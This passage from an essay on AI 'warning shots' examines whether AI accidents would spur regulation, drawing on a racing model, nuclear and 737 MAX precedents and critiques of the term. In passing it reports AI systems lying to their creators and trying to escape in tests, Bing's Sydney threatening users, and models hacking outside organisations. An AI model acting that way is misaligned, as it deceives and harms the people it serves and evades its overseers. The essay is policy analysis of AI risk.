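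The result also depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower received a quarter of the prize, the racing threshold in the example would double to 25. With equal shares, nobody would race. Tan therefore suggests treaties to share the gains. If a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, removing the incentive to deploy too early would require giving the follower about 49% of the prize.

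Liability would also change the payoffs, because only the leader would pay. Liu reports that Josh Hawley described the principle at the Senate hearing in September as "if you break it, you pay for it". Tan proposes collecting the money before deployment, since nobody might be left to pay after the worst disasters. A developer without an independent safety certificate would forfeit it. The ideal sum is twice each country's loss from the disaster. Tan accepts that this is impossible to collect, but in the example, a liability of 100, a tenth of one country's loss, would triple the racing threshold to 37.5.

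Tan concludes that warning shots fail unless they lead governments to change what competitors stand to gain or lose. One testable implication is that competitors will keep going after an accident if no new rule stops them. Waymo did so after the Tempe crash, and began charging passengers nine months later. But Herzberg's death harmed Uber far more than Waymo, and neither company expected to win everything. None of the three historical cases involved a disaster that would ruin every competitor equally, so they cannot be used to test the cancellation itself.

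### Whether past accidents are the wrong comparison

One objection, raised in 2026, is that all these precedents are misleading. When a new drug or a tanker caused a disaster, politicians were mostly safe and could wait for the public to demand action. An AI incident could be a sign of something that would kill politicians too. If they understood that, they would treat AI like a possible war with a powerful enemy, and might act before many people had died. Nuclear weapons would then be a better comparison, because governments understood how destructive they would be before anyone had exploded one.

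The nuclear comparison supports only half of this argument. American leaders did understand the danger early, but they responded by racing to build the bomb before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed international control or disarmament, but they could not agree on terms. Their first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963, 18 years after the bomb was first used and less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which brought them close to war and which many would call a warning shot.

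Some evidence suggests that politicians are more likely to act when they are personally in danger. On 9/11 the hijackers hit the Pentagon and were probably flying a fourth aircraft towards the Capitol or the White House, and Congress responded on a huge scale. Members of Congress also fly often, and the 737 MAX crashes led to the strongest law of the three automation cases. But COVID-19 put the British prime minister in intensive care and the US president in hospital, and no international ban on gain-of-function research followed, so personal danger may make politicians more likely to act only when people agree on what caused it.

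Tan's model starts from the same premise as this objection, that a disaster would harm everyone, but reaches the opposite conclusion. The difference depends on whether leaders think their rivals would stop too. There are small signs of cooperation. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China. This was only a proposal, and sharing information about accidents is much easier than stopping work, but the proposal would be hard to explain if the two countries saw no common interest.

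Historians could test whether politicians act faster on dangers that threaten them personally. They cannot learn from past accidents whether politicians would take a minor AI incident as evidence of such a danger. After an airliner model had crashed twice, for example, nobody had to infer the danger from a minor incident.

### The complaint that the term is circular

The writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, calls the usual definition "viciously circular". People say a warning shot will convince them that AI is dangerous, but they recognise an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them. Forecasts that "a warning shot will change minds" are then true by definition and give no information about what will happen.

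Gwern also explains why real warnings may go unrecognised. A warning shot by definition does little damage, so it will probably look incompetent or even funny. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. They knew it could not carry out the threats, and many responded with jokes and songs. Microsoft adjusted the product, and the public got used to it. Engineers use the term "normalization of deviance" for a related process in which people conclude that a fault is less dangerous than they had feared because it causes no immediate harm.

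The Lion Air jet had a near miss the day before it crashed, and the next crew never learned how the previous pilots had saved it. This supports Gwern's account of how organisations treat near misses. It doesn't support the stronger claim that they always treat them this way, since other incidents have led airlines and regulators to fix faults before anyone died.

People can avoid the circularity by agreeing beforehand which events would count as warning shots. *If Anyone Builds It* says that around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and this drew little reaction. That is useful evidence against the hopeful view, but the early expectation was informal, and many of the tests used artificial situations that made the behaviour easier to dismiss.

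A checklist can also be partly circular. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* requires that an event be sudden and come early enough, which an analyst can judge from the event itself. But it also requires that the event make an impression and turn people against AI development, which is the reaction a forecaster is trying to predict.

### How AI differs from trading, cars and aircraft

AI changes much faster than aircraft. The 737 MAX still had essentially the same design when Congress passed its law 658 days after the second crash. AI companies may replace their leading models several times in that period, so a law written around one model's failure could be out of date when it takes effect. Fast development can also strengthen the response, because similar incidents happen close together. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own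 records and found three cases of its models hacking outside organisations, and Meta revealed another case on 6 August. Repetition made it harder to blame one careless company, much as the second MAX crash made it harder to blame Lion Air. But frequent incidents could also weaken the response if people get used to them.

International rivalry mostly favours a weaker response. Senators could worry that regulating AI would help China dominate the world, a concern that didn't apply to requiring a second angle-of-attack sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX. China, the EU and Canada pushed the United States towards action by grounding the MAX before the FAA did. Foreign governments could exert similar pressure over AI if enough of them refused to admit a model that the United States considered safe. This pressure would have less effect on systems that a company uses only internally, or that a government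 wants for its armed forces.

AI is also at a disadvantage because it lacks a mature regulator. The FAA could ground an aircraft overnight and require a specific repair, but no US agency has comparable routine authority over AI models. Investigators would also struggle to say what the repair should be. After the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI companies cannot trace a model's misbehaviour in this way, because they train the model without understanding its internal workings, and that they instead retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

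However, an established regulator can keep a response small. When the new trading rules caused problems in 2015, specialists amended them without Congress needing to get involved. If a serious AI disaster happened without an AI regulator in place, Congress would have to choose between doing very little and creating an institution, as it did after 9/11. The lack of an agency therefore makes a response less likely, but could make any response larger.

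Victims matter because their families campaign for new laws. Relatives of the dead helped to pass the laws after the Colgan Air and 737 MAX crashes, and parents helped to pass those on chatbots. If an AI system killed passengers or patients, their relatives could campaign just as hard. But some feared AI disasters would leave people unsure whether AI had harmed them. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and if a terrorist used AI to design a virus, its origin could also be hard to establish. The evidence might be scattered across several accounts on different chatbots, and the companies that own the chatbots might no longer have the records or might not want to reveal them.

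Disruption that people notice in daily life can partly make up for a lack of individual victims. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* compares two cyberattacks. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, was technically simpler and never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved. An AI failure that emptied petrol stations might influence Congress more than a technically complex one that exposed some datasets.

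The strongest reason not to rely on warning shots is that the harm people see may differ from the larger risk. Another MAX crash would have looked like the first two, so a law that prevented a repeat also dealt with the main danger. The AI disasters that people survive will probably come from systems much weaker than a superintelligence, and the obvious remedy may have little to do with superintelligence. After an attack with an AI-designed virus, companies could argue that the world needs better AI to develop vaccines. After the July break-in, a government could require stronger barriers around AI tests and leave companies free to build more capable models. Such a rule would be sensible and could reasonably count as a success, but it would not address the risk that most writers on warning shots care about.
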